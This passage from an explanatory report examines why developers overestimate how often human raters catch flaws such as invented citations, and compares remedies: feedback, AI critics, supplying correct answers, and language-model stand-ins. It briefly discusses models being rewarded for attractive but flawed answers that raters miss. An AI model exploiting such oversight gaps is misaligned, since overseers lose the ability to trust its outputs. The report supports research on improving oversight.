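The evidence for each shift from 60.7% is borderline (a one-tailed p-value of about 0.06, when the usual limit is 0.05), although Anderson treats both as significant. The difference between the two informed groups is more convincing. It is nearly 13 points, about three times the standard error, so the instruction clearly didn't remove all the bias. The remaining bias was fairly small. Treating the known outcome as 0% or 100% gives a $w$ of 0.10 for bankruptcy and 0.16 for survival, well below the 0.40 from the picture experiment (neither calculation is in the paper). The experiment had no group that knew the outcome but didn't get the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction helped a little or not at all.

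Evidence is also mixed on whether professional experience reduces the bias. Anderson (2011) cites an earlier experiment in which auditors' years of experience made no difference, but Reeve, Holmes and colleagues found less bias among auditors with relevant experience (*Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement*, 2001).

Imagining the other person's position has worked no better. *Can the curse of knowing be lifted* (2020) used stories in which Tom leaves a voicemail for a friend. In one, he has been to a dance class that his friend Eileen is thinking of joining, and he tells her that he "can't think of better ways to spend my Tuesday evenings". The reader knows that the class was dull and that Tom is being sarcastic, but Eileen doesn't. Before predicting how she would take the message, readers had to say whether she knew how the class had gone, and the researchers corrected anyone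 who got this wrong. Readers still expected her to hear the sarcasm.

Reminding developers that raters haven't studied the model's faults adds nothing, because developers already know that. They don't know how much it affects what raters notice.

Such instructions may also fail because people choose to use what they know. In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue that people often deliberately use information they are supposed to ignore. A developer might think that her knowledge makes her estimate better, or might answer the question of how many raters *ought* to notice a fake citation. Having to justify herself wouldn't change her mind in either case, so Kennedy's results fit this explanation too. It can't account for every case, since the students who guessed others' earnings forecasts for Camerer and colleagues lost money by relying on what they knew. But a company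 can easily guard against deliberate use by asking a precise question, such as "How many of these 100 citations will our current raters mark as false?", instead of "Is this flaw visible?"

The order of answering and predicting may also matter. In one of Tullis and Feder's experiments, 130 students predicted how many people would know the answers to trivia questions without answering the questions first. Half of the questions appeared with their answers. Seeing an answer still affected the predictions, but they didn't get worse over three rounds, as they had in an experiment where students answered each question before predicting. The researchers warn against reading too much into a comparison between separate experiments. If the difference holds up, a developer should predict what raters will notice before she practises spotting the flaw.

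### What feedback can and can't teach

*Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) used the voicemail stories to test the effect of feedback. In the study, 142 Dutch students read 12 stories and rated how the listener would take each message, from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic). The listener never had reason to suspect sarcasm, so the right answer was always 1. Students then received one of two kinds of feedback, or none, and rated the same message again. Students given accuracy feedback learned how wrong their rating was. Narrative feedback continued the story, for example with Eileen looking for her dancing shoes because Tom had liked the class so much.

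The table shows the average ratings for the stories in which Tom was being sarcastic.

| Feedback | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| Accuracy | 2.68 | 1.80 |
| Narrative | 3.91 | 1.58 |

Damen and colleagues conclude that only narrative feedback removed the curse of knowledge. After narrative feedback, students gave the same second rating (1.43) whether Tom had been sarcastic or sincere. After accuracy feedback, their second ratings still differed (1.79 for sarcastic messages and 1.37 for sincere ones).

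That conclusion depends on second ratings, which students gave immediately after reading how Eileen had reacted, when they had more or less been given the answer. The first ratings are a better guide to what they learned, because from the second story onwards students had already received feedback on earlier stories. Accuracy feedback did much better on these first ratings. Students who received it started out at 2.68 on average, whereas those who received narrative feedback weren't reliably different from students who received none.

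Even the improvement from accuracy feedback may not mean that students got better at taking Eileen's point of view. Since the right answer was 1 every time, they could have learned to choose low numbers. In the earnings experiment, each of the eight companies had a different right answer, so students had no such pattern to learn, and feedback didn't help them. Feedback probably teaches people mostly the answer to the question they were asked and does little for their general judgment.

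Measured feedback may be enough for a developer. If raters found 30% of invented citations last month, she can plan for 30% this month without having to imagine being a rater. This is the main advantage of measured feedback over a warning, which leaves her to correct her own estimate by an unknown amount.

A measured detection rate applies only to the flaw, raters and model version tested. Training can lower the rate, as it did in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, so an earlier figure may be too high. Developers also can't assume that a result for invented citations applies to misquoted sources. Raters' comments might help there by showing how they go about the task. A report could give developers both the detection count and a few of the raters' explanations, such as "the references looked professional". Nobody seems to have tested that combination on developers.

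### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

All of these measurements depend on the planted errors being about as hard to find as the model's own. The person who plants an error knows where it is, so the curse of knowledge can affect her as well. If she wants errors that half of the raters will find, and her projection weight is 0.40, she'll choose errors that only 17% find. Her test will be much too hard, and she'll conclude that raters are worse than they are. A hurried writer might instead make the test too easy by inventing references so clumsy that anyone would doubt them.

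One remedy is to insert the model's own errors, such as citations it invented, into otherwise clean answers. The developer then has realistic errors in known places. Someone else should still check that each answer contains the intended flaw, as Liu and colleagues did with theirs.

A developer can also directly measure how often raters catch natural errors, if someone can find them all. This is tedious but possible for invented citations. If one answer in ten contains an invented citation and each answer has two references, checking 1,000 answers at two minutes per reference takes about 67 hours, costs about $1,000 at $15 an hour, and finds about 100 errors.

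It is harder to measure how often raters notice subtle reasoning mistakes, because the experts who supply the reference labels miss some too. Suppose experts find 60 of 100 natural errors, and raters notice 24 of those 60 but only 4 of the 40 that the experts missed. The true detection rate is 28%, but the developer will calculate 40%, because the errors that experts find tend to be the more visible ones. Planted errors avoid this problem, so it makes sense to test raters on both planted and natural errors and compare the results.

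Companies also use known answers to decide which raters to keep. That works only if people who do well on the test do well on the real task. Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Knowing Your Annotator* with people who rated how engaging video games were. Each person first took two one-minute tests, turning a mouse wheel to follow the brightness of a green screen and then the pitch of a tone. These tests predicted with up to 80% accuracy who would rate the games reliably.

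The result is encouraging but hard to transfer. Only 20 people's ratings counted, and ten of those people were crowdworkers who had performed best among 25 recruits on the same two tests. How engaging a game is has no correct answer, so "reliable" meant agreeing with the rest of the group. An attentive rater with working headphones can follow a tone but may still miss a false reference, because finding one also requires suspecting that it might be false.

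### Giving raters an AI critic

Developers can also try to raise the detection rate closer to what they expected. Two OpenAI studies gave people an AI model that points out possible errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries written to answer a question about a text. People who could read a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The researchers had also asked people to write some deliberately misleading summaries, and the criticisms helped people find the errors planted in those too.

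For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that a model had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers then trained a critic model on these examples. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and for naturally occurring errors, judges preferred its criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

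A gain of this size could change what a model learns. If help raised the detection rate for invented citations from 30% to 45%, the rate would exceed the 37.5% break-even point calculated earlier for a flaw that makes answers more attractive, and the reward would begin to favour answers without them. But finding 50% more flaws overall doesn't mean finding 50% more of each kind. A critic that can't search for a reference, for example, can't tell whether it exists any better than the rater can.

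Newer models still raise false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 results, the best AI evaluator objected to sound responses far more often than the students did. If a critic does the same, raters will have to check many groundless complaints, and under time pressure they may start to accept or reject them all.

Training a critic on planted bugs can also reintroduce the curse of knowledge, because the critic learns what the people who planted the bugs think a bug looks like. It may therefore be best at catching flaws that developers already know about. That would help correct a known blind spot in raters but not find a new one.

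### Giving raters the correct answer

A more direct way to close the knowledge gap is to show raters what the developer knows. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this at Meta when they collected written criticism to train *Shepherd*, an AI critic. Each annotator saw a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and described any errors in the candidate. The researchers included the correct answer to make errors easier to identify.

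One example is a recipe for modelling clay made from cornstarch and baking soda. The candidate answer calls for "baking power". The annotator pointed out that the writer had probably meant baking powder, which would also be wrong because the recipe needs baking soda. A rater who knew nothing about clay could easily have read "power" as a spelling mistake and approved the recipe.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many errors annotators would have found without the correct answer, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It is probably large for errors like the one in the clay recipe, just as Stiennon and colleagues' raters could see small flaws in summaries fairly easily when shown a corrected version alongside.

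Correct answers are expensive and sometimes don't exist. The researchers used reviewers from a specialist company at $8 per example, so the 1,317 examples they kept cost over $10,500. They mostly chose tasks that came with an answer, such as arithmetic and logic problems, but still had to discard examples in which an annotator found errors in the "correct" answer.

One set of news summaries had no correct answer, so the researchers used the summary that earlier raters had liked best. This brings back the problem of raters missing errors, because if those raters had believed a confident false statement, the next annotator would be comparing candidates with a summary that contains it.

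Wang and colleagues also collected criticism from knowledgeable users of Reddit and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept a comment that disputed an answer only if it had more votes than the answer. This can work for popular questions about web browsers, but few model outputs are seen by many people who know enough to correct them.

Raters who have been shown the answer also can no longer be used to measure what uninformed raters notice. Someone who has seen the correct recipe will find the mistake obvious and be as likely as the developer to overestimate how many others would spot it.

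### Language models as stand-in raters

Because people are bad at ignoring what they know, a developer might prompt a language model to respond as a rater who has never heard of the flaw. This would cost almost nothing and could run overnight on thousands of outputs. But information about the flaw may also influence the model's responses, and prompting it to disregard that information resembles the instructions that failed with auditors and readers.

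Research on exam questions gives reason to doubt that language models can stand in for raters. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared language models' estimates of question difficulty with real students' results. Larger and more capable models didn't reliably make better estimates. Telling a model to act as a weaker student didn't make it struggle with the questions that such students find hard, and the models tended to agree with one another more than with people.

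The developer could have the model do the rating without any warning and count the flaws it misses, instead of asking it to imagine a rater. But models miss different flaws than people do. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the students were best at catching ignored preferences, but the best AI evaluator caught fewer of those than of the cases where an assistant used information that didn't apply. A developer who relied on that evaluator to stand in for raters would think they needed the most help with the flaw they find easiest to catch.

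A stand-in for raters may do better if it is built from observation, like the two automatic tests that Wen and colleagues chose after watching their evaluators work. But building one requires a pilot with people first. The company can use the prediction test to check any stand-in by entering the stand-in's predictions alongside the developers' and seeing which are more accurate.

### Comparing the methods

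Developers can reduce their overestimation of raters by improving their own predictions or by helping raters perform as well as they expected. Feedback and counterexplanation improve developers' predictions, while critics and correct answers help raters. Only the prediction test can show whether the curse of knowledge was the problem, but the other methods can still be worth using if it wasn't.

| Method | Cost | Evidence | How it can fail |
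|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test with planted errors | About $150 to $1,500 in rating time in the example, plus the work of planting | No published trial with AI developers | Too few predictors to separate knowledge from optimism |
| Warnings and imagining the rater's view | Almost nothing | Little or no benefit in several experiments | The developer believes that she has corrected her estimate |
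| Counterexplanation | A few minutes per flaw | Eliminated the bias in one experiment by Kennedy | The developer can't think of the real reason why raters miss the flaw |
| Measured detection rates | A new measurement for each flaw and each major change to the model | Helped Damen and colleagues' students, but not those in the earnings experiment | The figure goes out of date or doesn't apply to other flaws |
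| AI critic | Training the critic, then little per output | People found more flaws in summaries and code | Imaginary errors, and flaws that the critic can't see either |
| Correct answer beside the output | $8 per example for Wang and colleagues | No comparison with raters who lacked the answer | The answer is wrong, or nobody knows it |
| Language model as stand-in rater | Almost nothing | Models misjudge what people find hard | The model misses different flaws from people |
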